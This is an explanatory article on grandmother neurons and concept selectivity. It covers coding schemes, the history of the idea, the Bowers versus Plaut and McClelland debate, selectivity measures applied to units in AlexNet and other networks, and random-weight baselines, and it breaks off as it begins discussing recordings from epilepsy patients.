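# Grandmother neurons and clustering in the hidden layers of neural networks

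## What a grandmother neuron is

A grandmother neuron is a single nerve cell, or a single element of an artificial neural network, that stands for one meaningful thing, such as a particular person, a building or a word. The name comes from a joke about brain cells that respond to a person's grandmother and to nothing else. Neuroscientists have argued since the late 1960s about whether brains contain such cells. The question arose again for artificial networks because some of their elements respond to one recognisable concept, although nobody designed them to. One explanation is that activity inside a network gathers into separate clusters, and that this clustering is enough to make single elements stand for single concepts. Judging this explanation requires some network vocabulary and a definition strict enough to exclude some cells.

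### Units and activation vectors

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The first layer receives the input, for example the brightness of every pixel in an image. The last gives the answer, perhaps a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The layers in between are hidden layers: the training data fix what goes in and what ought to come out, and leave open what happens on the way. One element of a layer is a unit. It takes the outputs x₁ to xₙ of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant (the bias, b), and passes the sum through an activation function f:

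a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training adjusts the network's weights and biases in many small steps that bring its answers closer to the right ones. Many papers also call units "neurons". To avoid confusion, "neuron" here means a brain cell, except in the phrase "grandmother neuron", which covers both brain cells and units.

Without an activation function a stack of layers would amount to one large weighted sum. Two common choices are

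ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs 0 for any negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) maps every sum to a value between −1 and 1. For sums of −2, 0 and 2, ReLU gives 0, 0 and 2, while tanh gives about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. An output of 0 is therefore a natural "off" state for a ReLU unit. A tanh unit has no equally clear "off" state, because a value near −1 can carry as much information as a value near 1, so researchers have to decide which values count as a response.

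A layer's activation vector is the list of its units' outputs for one input. A layer of three units might give (0, 2.1, 0.3) for one photograph and (0.4, 1.8, 0) for the next. Each vector is a point in a space with one axis per unit, so a thousand photographs give a thousand points. If one unit responds only to cats, the cat photographs lie far out along that unit's axis and the other photographs stay near zero on it.

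A layer can also separate cats from the rest without any such unit. Suppose that in a layer of two units, cats produce outputs of (1, 1), dogs (1, 0) and birds (0, 1). The sum of the two outputs exceeds 1.5 only for cats, so the next layer can pick them out. But the first unit responds to both cats and dogs, and the second to both cats and birds, so neither is a cat unit. The information that separates cats from the rest lies along a diagonal between the two units' axes.

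### Local, sparse and distributed codes

*Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010) restates definitions that McClelland published with Geoffrey Hinton and David Rumelhart in 1986. A local code uses one unit for each entity. A distributed code represents each entity by a pattern of activity over many units, and every unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. A sparse code falls between the two, with only a few units active for any one entity, though each unit may still be active for many entities.

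The codes differ enormously in how much they can represent. As Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, notes, n on/off units can represent n concepts locally, while the same units have 2ⁿ possible patterns. For 100 units the numbers are these:

| Code | Units active at once | Possible patterns | Patterns that include a given unit |
|---|---|---|---|
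| Local | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Sparse | 5 | 75,287,520 | 3,764,376 |
| Distributed, any combination | 0 to 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 6.3 × 10²⁹ |

The middle figure is the number of ways to choose five units from a hundred, 100!/(5! × 95!), and the figure in the last row is the number of combinations of on and off, 2¹⁰⁰. The right-hand column matters more for grandmother neurons. In the local code, one active unit identifies the entity. In the sparse code, it leaves more than 3.7 million candidates, and in the fully distributed code it rules out only half of the patterns. These capacities also depend on the layer representing one thing at a time, and overlapping patterns cause further problems when several things are present.

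The largest code is not always best for a network. Plaut and McClelland argue that tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs favour dense activity, because overlap lets the network generalise. Overlap causes interference when the pairings are arbitrary, as in putting names to faces or recognising words, so those tasks favour sparse activity. On their account, a network arrives at its degree of sparseness through learning.

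Counting the stimuli that a group of neurons can distinguish does not settle which code the group uses, despite the gap between n and 2ⁿ. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee (1996) recorded from 14 face-responsive neurons in macaque monkeys and estimated that N neurons could distinguish about 3 × 2^(0.4N) faces with 50% accuracy. Each further neuron multiplied the number of faces by about 1.3, and they concluded that the code was distributed. Page (2017) rejects this inference in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, because units in a local code usually respond by degrees. A cell for Page's great-aunt would respond quite strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. Its activity would help an observer tell those two apart although it represents neither, and every further cell would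 add information of the same sort. Page reports that a simulated face-recognition network built with a local code reproduced the pattern in the monkey data. To identify the code, one has to know what each cell responds to most and what effect its response has.

How many units are active is also separate from how the things that activate one unit are related. Plaut and McClelland treat these as two dimensions, and call a neuron "multiplex" if it responds to several apparently unrelated entities. A close equivalent in artificial networks is the polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated concepts, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse code can contain many such cells. In the rodent hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, the same neuron can mark entirely different places in two very similar environments, even though few neurons are active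 in either.

### Where the idea came from

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski made the proposal seriously before it appeared as a joke. In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), he predicted single neurons for faces, hands, emotional expressions, animate objects and locations. He called them gnostic neurons and supposed that they were grouped together in specialised areas of the cortex. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the prediction to three bodies of work. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells further along the visual pathway respond more selectively but tolerate more change in the stimulus's position. Karl Pribram, Mortimer Mishkin and others had shown that damage to the inferior temporal cortex impairs visual recognition in monkeys. Konorski also knew of patients who, after a brain injury, could no longer recognise one class of things,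 such as faces. He extended Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy to account for such specific losses.

Jerry Lettvin, who did not know of Konorski's proposal, coined "grandmother cell" in a story he told in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gross dates this to 1967 in his abstract and "around 1969" in his text. The later date fits better, since the story borrows the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, which came out in 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether alive or stuffed, upright or upside down, in a photograph or a caricature. He removes them all from Portnoy's brain. Afterwards, Portnoy remembers a red dress that walked around the house and the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but not who wore the dress or cooked the blintzes. He still understands what a mother is but can't remember his own. The surgeon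 then turns to grandmother cells.

By 1972 the term was familiar enough for the vision scientist Horace Barlow to criticise the idea without defining it. His paper, "Single units and sensation: A neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology?", gave highly selective neurons a central place in perception. But according to *Horace Barlow* (2021), an article on his work, he argued against "pontifical cells", single neurons for the percept of a unique object. William James had used that phrase in 1890 for one supreme cell to which consciousness attaches. Barlow instead proposed more numerous "cardinal" cells, with a small number active for each percept. In today's terms that is closer to a sparse code than to a local one. He seems to have viewed grandmother cells more favourably later. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes a 2009 chapter in which Barlow wrote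 that researchers could by then record from them reliably. By that time, several recordings from patients were well known, including one of a neuron that fired in response to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston.

The term "grandmother cell" has no single agreed meaning. The philosopher of science Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, points out that writers left open whether the cell responds to *my* grandmother or to *a* grandmother, and whether it has to respond to voices and smells as well as sights. Konorski's examples were mostly categories, whereas Lettvin's was an individual. Coltheart (2017), in *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, proposes keeping "grandmother cell" for a unit that responds to one physical object and "gnostic unit" for one that responds to every member of a category. He counts both as local representations.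 Roy uses "grandmother cell" more broadly to include cells for categories such as animals, cars and houses, arguing that abstraction is the whole point of the idea. The broader usage suits artificial networks better, because they are usually trained on categories. "Concept" can then mean an individual or a category, as long as the writer specifies which.

### Four conditions and two senses

Four conditions recur in these accounts, though few authors state all of them together:

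1. The neuron or unit responds to nearly all instances of the concept.
2. It does so whatever form the instances take.
3. It responds to almost nothing else.
4. The system uses it for that concept.

The first and third conditions are converses. The first requires the cell to respond whenever the grandmother is present, and the third requires her to be present whenever the cell responds. A cell can meet one condition and fail the other. A neuron that fires at every human face meets the first but fails the third, because it can't distinguish her from other people. A neuron that fires only when she wears one particular hat may meet the third, but it fails the first because it misses her most of the time.

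Requiring invariance to form helps rule out units that only appear to meet the first condition. A unit might respond to every picture of a grandmother in a collection because all the pictures show her from the front in the same armchair. Lettvin's list of stuffed, inverted and caricatured mothers is a comic statement of the requirement. The range of invariance required depends on the system. Gross notes that the original grandmother cell worked across the senses, and that the term later narrowed to vision. Roy, starting from what he calls the stricter definition, requires the same response to a picture, a written name and a spoken one. For a network that receives only images, it is fair to require invariance to size, angle, lighting and style of depiction.

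Exclusivity is the hardest requirement to apply in practice. No experimenter can show a neuron everything, so a neuron that responded to only one thing in a test set might also have responded to things outside it. Plaut and McClelland conclude that one can only estimate how sparse its responses are within the sample. Weak responses are another problem, because hardly any cell is exclusive if "responds" means any activity above zero. Defenders of the idea therefore use a stricter criterion for what counts as a response. Page requires that a unit respond *maximally* to its own familiar face or word. The psychologist Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, allows weaker responses to similar categories and says that identification happens when the neuron fires beyond some threshold. These allowances are reasonable, but they make exclusivity depend on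 the choice of threshold, so two authors can disagree about whether a cell qualifies even when they look at the same recording.

The fourth condition distinguishes a cell that the system uses from one whose activity merely correlates with something. Information can be present without being used directly for the purpose in question. Plaut and McClelland's example is the retina, which contains all the visual information needed to recognise an object but cannot recognise one, because later areas have to transform the signal first. Similarly, a hidden unit could track the presence of cats perfectly but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it would change nothing downstream. The natural test is ablation, which means switching the unit off and checking what the network can no longer do. Portnoy's surgeon performed this experiment, and his result was much cleaner than a real one is likely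 to be.

A grandmother neuron in the strict sense meets all four conditions. The weak sense drops exclusivity and use, and relaxes "nearly all instances" and "whatever form". It requires only that the activity of a neuron or unit dependably tends to follow a distinction that a person can name. A unit that is more active on average for animals than for vehicles qualifies, even if it responds to thousands of different images and the network works well without it. So does a neuron that fires to the Leaning Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but to no other landmark in the test. Weak grandmother neurons are much easier to find than strict ones, and a report that some unit is "interpretable" normally supports only the weak claim.

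### Several cells for one grandmother

The four conditions allow a concept to have more than one cell. Gross allows for many grandmother cells with the same response properties, so losing one or two need not destroy the percept. In Lettvin's story, the surgeon had to remove thousands. Page thinks this redundancy is helpful, because a system with only one cell per face could no longer recognize a grandmother if her cell died.

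Many cells can fire for the grandmother without forming a distributed pattern. If they are redundant copies, each cell identifies her by itself, and extra copies add only reliability. In a distributed pattern, each cell is ambiguous on its own, and only the combination identifies her. The two arrangements also differ in how many concepts they can represent. If 100 units are divided into groups of five identical copies, they can represent 20 concepts. If any five units can form a pattern, the same 100 units can represent more than 75 million. Five units are active at a time in both cases, so the number of active units alone cannot distinguish the two arrangements.

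Redundancy complicates the ablation test. Removing one of several copies may change nothing, and an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the system does not use the cell. The fair test is to switch off all the copies and check whether the system loses that concept but keeps others.

### The dispute over what a unit codes

In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), Bowers defended local codes (he says "localist") against the prevailing view that brains use distributed ones. His central claim was that a given unit codes for one familiar thing, does not directly contribute to representing anything else, and has an output that an observer can interpret. Asim Roy, an information-systems researcher, requires only the last of these. In *A theory of the brain* (2012), he counts a cell as localist if it has "meaning and interpretation" even when the observer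 doesn't know what other cells are doing. By that standard, local codes begin in the retina, where some cells respond to edges of a particular orientation, and grandmother cells are the special case in which the meaning is a complex concept.

Plaut and McClelland replied to Bowers in 2010 that a code is local or distributed only *relative to a set of entities*, an objection that also applies to Roy. Their test case is the interactive activation model, which McClelland and Rumelhart built in 1981 to explain how people perceive letters in words. Units in the model's bottom layer stand for strokes, those in the middle layer for letters at each of four positions, and those in the top layer for whole words. The word "time" activates the units for t in first place, i in second, m in third and e in fourth, and these activate the unit for "time".

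The unit for t in first place is active for "time", "tree", "take" and every other four-letter word that begins with t. Plaut and McClelland therefore call the letter layer local with respect to letters and distributed with respect to words. With an alphabet of 26 letters, the layer needs 4 × 26 = 104 units. By activating four at a time, it can distinguish 26⁴ = 456,976 strings, whereas a local code would need a separate unit for each string.

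Roy considers the same unit localist because it has a label, "t", and can be interpreted without looking at other units. He attributes its activation by many words to the model's structure, and does not take it as evidence that the unit lacks a meaning. He concludes that a neuron's response to many things does not by itself show that it belongs to a distributed code, since those things may share one feature that the neuron represents.

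The four conditions remove much of the disagreement. If the concept is "t in first place", the unit responds whenever the concept occurs and to nearly nothing else, and the model relies on the unit, so within the model's narrow domain it comes close to a strict grandmother unit. If the concept is "time", the same unit fails on exclusivity. Whether a unit is a grandmother neuron therefore depends on the concept, and Plaut and McClelland are right that one must name the concepts first. Roy is right that the letter unit differs from a polysemantic one, whose causes share nothing that a person would recognise, but his criterion is too permissive to identify grandmother neurons in the strict sense. In the interactive activation model the designers labelled the units, but in a brain or a trained network an observer has to supply the labels, and an ingenious enough observer can find some description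 for a great many units.

Bowers resisted the conclusion that the letter layer represents words. If it did, he argued, its pattern of activity should support the same functions as the word unit. Plaut and McClelland think this is false as a statement about activity but sensible as a statement about knowledge. Activity is what a stimulus evokes, while a network's knowledge is in the strengths of its connections. The model's knowledge that "time" is a word lies entirely in the connections between one word unit and its letters, so if that unit is removed, "time" is no longer a word to the model. A recording of selective activity shows what a cell responds to, which is what the first three conditions concern. The fourth condition is whether the system's knowledge of the concept depends on that cell, and a recording alone cannot show this. Even the word units respond somewhat to other words. For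 example, "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue".

A harder question is what counts as one entity. Plaut and McClelland give the example of a piece of toast that Bowers ate one morning. He had never seen that piece before, so he must have recognised it from his experience of other toast. A single unit for all toast would explain this, but it would not distinguish buttered slices from burnt ones. Separate units for each variety would have the same problem, because some context will require a finer distinction. If every slice he had eaten had its own unit, recognising a new slice would depend on a large group of these units, which Plaut and McClelland say is no longer a local representation.

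Bowers replies that the theory has always been about familiar things only. A tulip on McClelland's dining table would have its own unit only if he could tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit would be enough, and the vividness of this particular tulip may come from activity at all levels of the visual system. Bowers objects for the same reason to experiments that look for grandmother cells by showing monkeys unfamiliar human faces. Bowers, Martin and Gale make this objection in the title of their paper, *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

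This reply answers the worry that there are too few neurons for every object in the world, but it also limits the claim. If the tulip unit identifies the flower while a broad pattern of activity carries its shade and shape, then the system uses both local and distributed codes, and the grandmother neuron is a claim about only one part of it. Page accepts this. He holds that one can believe in local codes for words or faces without rejecting distributed codes elsewhere.

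Coltheart also argued against Bowers that "your grandmother" is an individual, not a category. Bowers answered that selective neurons occur at different levels of description, with some responding to hands in general and others to one actress. The same choice of level applies to image classifiers, because the class labels are a convenient set of concepts but not the only possible one. A unit that responds to all dogs and nothing else fails the exclusivity condition for "dalmatian" but meets it for "dog", even if "dog" is not one of the labels.

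## How the selectivity of a single unit is measured

Once an observer has named a concept, the first and third conditions can be checked by counting how many instances of the concept make the unit respond and how many other things do. Image classifiers are convenient for this because their photographs come with class labels and a researcher can run every one of them through the network. The resulting scores measure selectivity, which is how far a unit's response separates one class from all the others. Researchers use several scores, and these disagree so much that the same unit can look like a near-perfect grandmother neuron on one score and a poor one on another.

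### The main measures

Precision is the simplest measure. The researcher takes the images that activate the unit most strongly, usually the top 60 or 100, and finds the share that belong to a single class. Zhou and colleagues, who used the measure in 2015, asked people what the top 60 images showed and called a unit an "object detector" if more than 75% of the images showed the same kind of thing. Precision measures exclusivity only among these top images. It doesn't account for class members outside them, so it can't test whether the unit responds to nearly all instances of the class.

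Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or the mean-activity score for short, compares averages:

(m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's mean response to its best class and m₂ is its mean response to the others. For a unit whose output is never negative, the score runs from 0 (equal means) to 1 (no response outside the class). It combines the first and third conditions in one number, and because it uses averages, it does not show how many images produced the response. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* with invented data for ten classes of 100 images. A unit that responds to only one image scores 1, the same as a unit that responds strongly to all 100 images of one class and to nothing else. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more to every member of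 one class, scores only 0.06. The score is also a poor way to compare networks with different activation functions, because negative outputs can push it above 1. For example, a tanh unit with m₁ = 0.5 and m₂ = −0.1 scores 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

Other measures come from signal detection and need a threshold above which the unit counts as responding. The hit rate is the share of the class's images that the unit responds to, and tests the first condition. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that it responds to, and tests the third. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and maximum informedness is the unit's highest informedness across all thresholds and classes.

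The strictest requirement is complete separation, which Bowers and his colleagues use as the criterion for localist units. Every image of the class must activate the unit more than any image from outside the class. A unit that passes meets both the first and third conditions on the test images. Because a single image can make a unit fail, Gale and colleagues added a graded version, top-class selectivity, which is the share of the class's images that activate the unit more than every image from every other class.

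In activation maximisation, an algorithm generates an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible, and a person looks at what it resembles, instead of ranking photographs. This can suggest a concept to test, but it tests none of the four conditions, since a unit whose ideal stimulus looks like a lighthouse may still respond to thousands of other things. The measures based on photographs test invariance only as far as the photographs vary. None of them tests whether the network uses the unit, because that requires ablation.

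### One unit, several scores

Suppose a data set has 1,000 classes of 1,300 images each. A unit fires for 30% of the images in class A and 1% of the images in each other class. Its mean activation is 0.30 for class A and 0.01 for the rest, and its 100 strongest responses are all to images from class A.

The unit fires for 30% of the 1,300 images of A, which is 390 images, and for 1% of the 1,298,700 other images, which is 12,987. Of the 13,377 images that make the unit fire, about 2.9% therefore belong to A.

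| Measure | Condition it bears on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top 100 | Exclusivity, strongest responses only | 100% |
| Mean-activity score | Nearly all instances and exclusivity, mixed | 0.94 |
| Hit rate | Nearly all instances | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | Exclusivity | 1% |
| Share of firing images that belong to A | Exclusivity | 2.9% |
| Maximum informedness | Nearly all instances and exclusivity | about 0.3 |
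| Complete separation | Nearly all instances and exclusivity | fails |

The unit misses 70% of the images in A, although the first two rows describe an excellent detector of that class. An observer who guessed "A" whenever the unit fired would be wrong 97 times in 100, because images outside A outnumber those in it by 999 to 1 and the unit fires at 1% of them. For half of the images that make the unit fire to belong to A, this false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.03%. A good test of exclusivity therefore has to account for how rare the concept is.

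### The butterfly unit in AlexNet

The discrepancy is just as large in a real network. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. AlexNet is a convolutional network, so its earlier layers apply each filter, a small set of weights, at many positions in the image. The researchers ran about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then scored 233 filters in the last convolutional layer (conv5), and 2,738 and 2,239 units in the two fully connected hidden layers after it (fc6 and fc7).

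No hidden unit completely separated a class from the rest. In fc7, 1,487 units had a mean-activity score above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Gale and colleagues had earlier reported averages for the same layer of 0.85 for the mean-activity score, 15.4% for precision in the top 100, and less than 0.25% for top-class selectivity. A unit could also have a high mean-activity score for more than one class. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among its top 100 images was the orangutan, with 14%.

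One fc6 unit's responses to Monarch butterflies were spread over its entire range, although its strongest responses and its mean-activity score of 0.92 made it look like a Monarch detector. Of its 60 strongest responses, 59 were to Monarchs. Those 59 were less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs the network classified correctly, and 72 of the 1,241 produced no activity.

At the threshold with the highest informedness, 0.82, the unit responds to far more Monarchs but also to a great many other images. Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" above 99% at this threshold, but by their own definition, an informedness of 0.82 limits that rate to at most 18%. Their figure is actually the share of images activating the unit that were not Monarchs, the counterpart of the 97% in the worked example (their other numbers imply slightly less than 99%). The criticism still holds, because although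 the unit's activity makes a Monarch more likely, most images that activate it show something else.

The best hidden unit in the whole network, another Monarch unit, had a top-class selectivity of only 8%, but this figure needs more caution. AlexNet's output layer has one unit for each class, trained to respond to that class, yet its goldfinch unit reached only 8.4%. After the softmax, a final step that turns the outputs into probabilities, this rose to 95.2%. The first score was low because a few images of other things activated the unit strongly, even though nearly all goldfinch photographs activated it more than most other photographs did. A low top-class score therefore does not prove that a unit is a bad detector. The Monarchs that the hidden unit missed and the many other images that activated it are better evidence against it.

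Gale and colleagues also checked two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which others had trained on objects or scenes. They took 49 units that Network Dissection, a method that compares where a unit is active with labelled regions of images, had identified as bus detectors. Their test set of 100,000 ImageNet photographs included 300 of buses. No unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most. One of the best VGG-16 units had 53, whereas a random hundred images would contain about 0.3. It was active for 99% of the bus photographs but also for 49% of the others, although its mean response to buses was ten times as high. This strong preference for buses makes the unit a grandmother neuron only in the weak sense.

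They concluded that the hidden layers of such networks contain no true object detectors. They grant that what counts as an object detector is partly a matter of convention, and suggest as a tolerable standard that, at some threshold, a unit should give more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The evidence covers thousands of units and every class in AlexNet, but only buses in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. ImageNet's single labels may also count against a unit unfairly, since a bus detector's response to a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "traffic light" would count as a false alarm.

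### Choosing a measure and a threshold

Whether a unit counts as selective also depends on the cut-off. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, points out that Bowers and his co-authors set the cut-off for a localist unit at 0.5 on their score in 2014, 0.1 in 2016 and 0.3 in 2017. The numbers of localist units in those papers are therefore not comparable. Martin trained various networks on three data sets and compared four measures. Each measure placed many units close together at the bottom or top of its scale, and two gave inflated scores to units that were rarely active. He prefers maximum informedness and treats selectivity as a matter of degree.

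Average precision, a measure used for units in language models, needs no cut-off. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by a unit's value, before the activation function, at the last token (a word or piece of a word). For each sentence that expresses the concept, it calculates the share of sentences from the top of the list down to that point that express it. The average of these shares is the score. Every sentence that expresses the concept counts, including those at the bottom, so a unit can't score well on its top few responses alone. The unit in the worked example would get about 0.09 if its weaker responses to A were mixed evenly with its responses to other classes.

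### What people see in synthesised images

Gale and colleagues tested whether synthesised images are a good guide to selectivity by showing them to 333 people. For each unit, a generator network made 100 realistic images that strongly activated the unit, and participants saw all 100 in a grid. They had to say whether the images shared an object, an animal or a place and, if so, name it. Five or six people judged each grid.

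For 59.3% of output units, at least 80% of the judges saw a common object. In the hidden layers, the share was 4.3% for conv5 and 3.1% for fc6. When the judges agreed on an object, it matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph 95.4% of the time in the output layer, 34.1% in conv5 and 23.3% in fc6. One conv5 filter produced images that everybody took for dogs. Its most activating photograph did show a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activity was "monitor".

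So the few interpretable images are weak evidence for grandmother neurons. The other units may still respond to something meaningful, despite the low percentages. Participants learned in the practice trials to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that responded to fur or stripes would have failed.

### Parts, textures and scenes

A similar objection applies to every score that uses class labels. A hidden unit may respond reliably to something the data set does not label, such as a wheel, a woven texture or a street scene. Suppose wheels appear in every photograph of 20 classes out of 1,000 and in no others, and a unit responds to exactly those photographs. The unit detects wheels perfectly, but when it is tested as a bicycle unit, it has a hit rate of 100% and only 5% of the images that activate it show bicycles. Martin mentions an actual wheel-selective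 unit, and removing it mainly hurt the recognition of Model T Fords, bicycles and unicycles.

Gale and colleagues partly concede the point, since they suppose that their butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. Their result therefore applies only to detectors of whole labelled objects. Hidden layers may still contain detectors of parts, but anyone who claims that a unit detects a part has to name the part and test the claim on new images with and without it. A description based on the images that activate the unit most strongly is evidence only if it also predicts the unit's responses to these new images.

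*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) automates the search for unlabelled concepts. It uses a vision-language model, a network that takes both pictures and text, to judge whether a single visual feature or concept explains the 20 images, out of 50,000, that activate a unit most. Heatmaps show where in each image the unit is active. This method is not restricted to class labels, but it still measures a form of precision. The 20 images are 0.04% of the set, so a unit could pass while responding fairly strongly to thousands of unrelated images outside the top 20.

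Even a correct label for a unit's strongest responses can leave out much of its behaviour. Martin reproduces a unit from a 1995 network for logic problems. The unit's activations fell into four separate bands: one for inputs that produced no activity, and one each for the connectives "if … then", "not both … and" and "or". If the unit were scored only on its best class, it would be classed as selective for one connective, although its level of activity distinguishes all three.

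### What random weights can do

A selectivity score is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as a random direction in the space of activation vectors. The researcher draws a random weight for each unit in a layer and computes the weighted sum of the units' outputs for every image. This sum serves as the output of an artificial unit. If such sums are as selective as the real units, the layer contains information about the concept but has no special tendency to represent it in single units. A fair comparison uses as many random directions as there are units, because the best of 4,096 will usually score higher than the best of ten by chance. It also needs a measure based on ranking, because random sums are often negative and the mean-activity score doesn't work with negative values.

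The other baseline is an untrained network with random weights. It shows how much selectivity comes from the architecture and the test images alone. Studies have found a surprising amount of selectivity for number and for faces in such networks.

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, tested a network trained only to recognise objects. They showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots, in three styles that varied the size, density and shape of the dots. They used seven images for each of 16 numbers in each style, or 336 in all. A unit counted as number-selective if its response varied significantly with number (p < 0.01) but not with style or the combination of the two. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion.

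Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more images. With 20 images per combination instead of seven, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. With the original seven, 12.8% of units in an untrained network passed the test, more than in the trained one. They concluded that the number detectors appeared only because the sample was too small.

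That conclusion is mostly right, but small-sample noise can't explain the whole result. If responses had nothing to do with the images, about 1% of units would pass the test for number by chance, and 9.6% is far above that. More images also make it harder for a unit to show no significant effect of style, because a larger sample reveals smaller effects. Many of the original units probably varied with number and, slightly, with style. Units can still pass the test with a large sample. When Zhang and Wu trained the same network to count, about 60% of its units qualified with 100 images per combination. The units in the object-recognition network were therefore much less invariant than they first appeared.

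Nieder's group later partly confirmed the result for untrained networks. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports many number-selective units before training, but their preferred numbers were concentrated near the two ends of the range and their responses were more variable than in the trained network. The distribution of preferred numbers and the variability of responses can therefore distinguish trained from untrained selectivity, which a count of selective units can't do.

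The evidence for face-selective units without training has held up better. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) reported them in an AlexNet with shuffled weights. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) gave a fuller account, using 100 versions of AlexNet with random weights. The researchers showed the networks grey-scale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces (p < 0.001), counting each filter at each position as one unit. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, but chance would produce only about 22 such units. The preference also held for four sets of faces not used to select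 the units, and it weakened for faces with their parts rearranged. Such units were very rare in the first two layers, so the preference seems to require several layers of random weights.

These are differences between averages, so the units are grandmother neurons in the weak sense at most. Baek and colleagues also found units that preferred various non-face objects, as one would expect if random weights produce preferences of all kinds. Showing that training has created concept units therefore requires finding more such units, or more selective ones, than an untrained copy of the network has when tested on the same images.

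Selectivity present before training may also be irrelevant to the trained network's performance. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* examined units that preferred the same number before and after the network learned to classify numbers. Accuracy was 99.7% with these units disconnected and 25% with only these units connected.

### Why a finite set of stimuli can't prove exclusivity

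Since no test set contains everything, silence outside the concept never proves exclusivity. The problem is worst for small test sets, in which sheer rarity of response can pass for selectivity. In a theoretical model with random weights, *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells* defines a neuron as selective if it fires for exactly one stimulus in the set. Suppose a neuron fires for any given stimulus with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. With L stimuli, the probability that it qualifies is

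L × 0.01 × 0.99^(L − 1)

With 100 stimuli this is 37%, and with 1,000 it is 0.04%. The neuron is the same in both cases.

A large sample can put an upper limit on a unit's false-alarm rate. If the unit stays silent for N randomly chosen images outside the concept, the highest rate p compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives roughly p = 3/N. For 336 images the limit is about 0.9%. For 1.3 million it is 2.3 in a million, which would still allow about six false alarms a day in video at 30 frames a second. The limit applies only to images of the kind sampled, so a unit that stays silent for a million photographs may still respond to drawings or to images designed to activate it.

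The list of concepts is also finite, which affects two measures proposed in 2026. *ConceptTracer* (2026) first calculates a unit's *saliency* for each concept, which is the mutual information between them, or how much the unit's activity reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. The unit's *selectivity* for a concept is its saliency for that concept divided by the sum of its saliencies for all concepts tested. A unit with a saliency of 0.3 for cats and 0.1 for each of seven other animals has a selectivity for cats of 0.75 if the list contains only cats and one other animal, but 0.30 if it contains all eight. The paper acknowledges this dependence on the list.

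*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which applies a related measure to networks for tabular data, replaces mutual information with a unit's rank. The score is higher when a smaller fraction of units carry at least as much information about the concept. Some unit always ranks first, even in a layer where every unit carries little information about the concept, so the score also needs to be compared with chance. The paper derives the distributions expected by chance, and *ConceptTracer* calculates empirical p-values for the same purpose. A low p-value means that the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not rule out that other things activate the unit, including concepts that nobody put on the list.

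## Concept-selective neurons in the brain

The number of stimuli researchers can test limits studies of brains much more than studies of artificial networks. A researcher can run more than a million photographs through AlexNet, but a hospital patient can look at only about a hundred in half an hour. Both the best-known evidence for grandmother neurons and the main argument against interpreting that evidence in the strict sense come from sessions of this kind.

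### Recordings from epilepsy patients

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, at sites chosen only for clinical reasons. Fine wires at the electrode tips picked up spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send, in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

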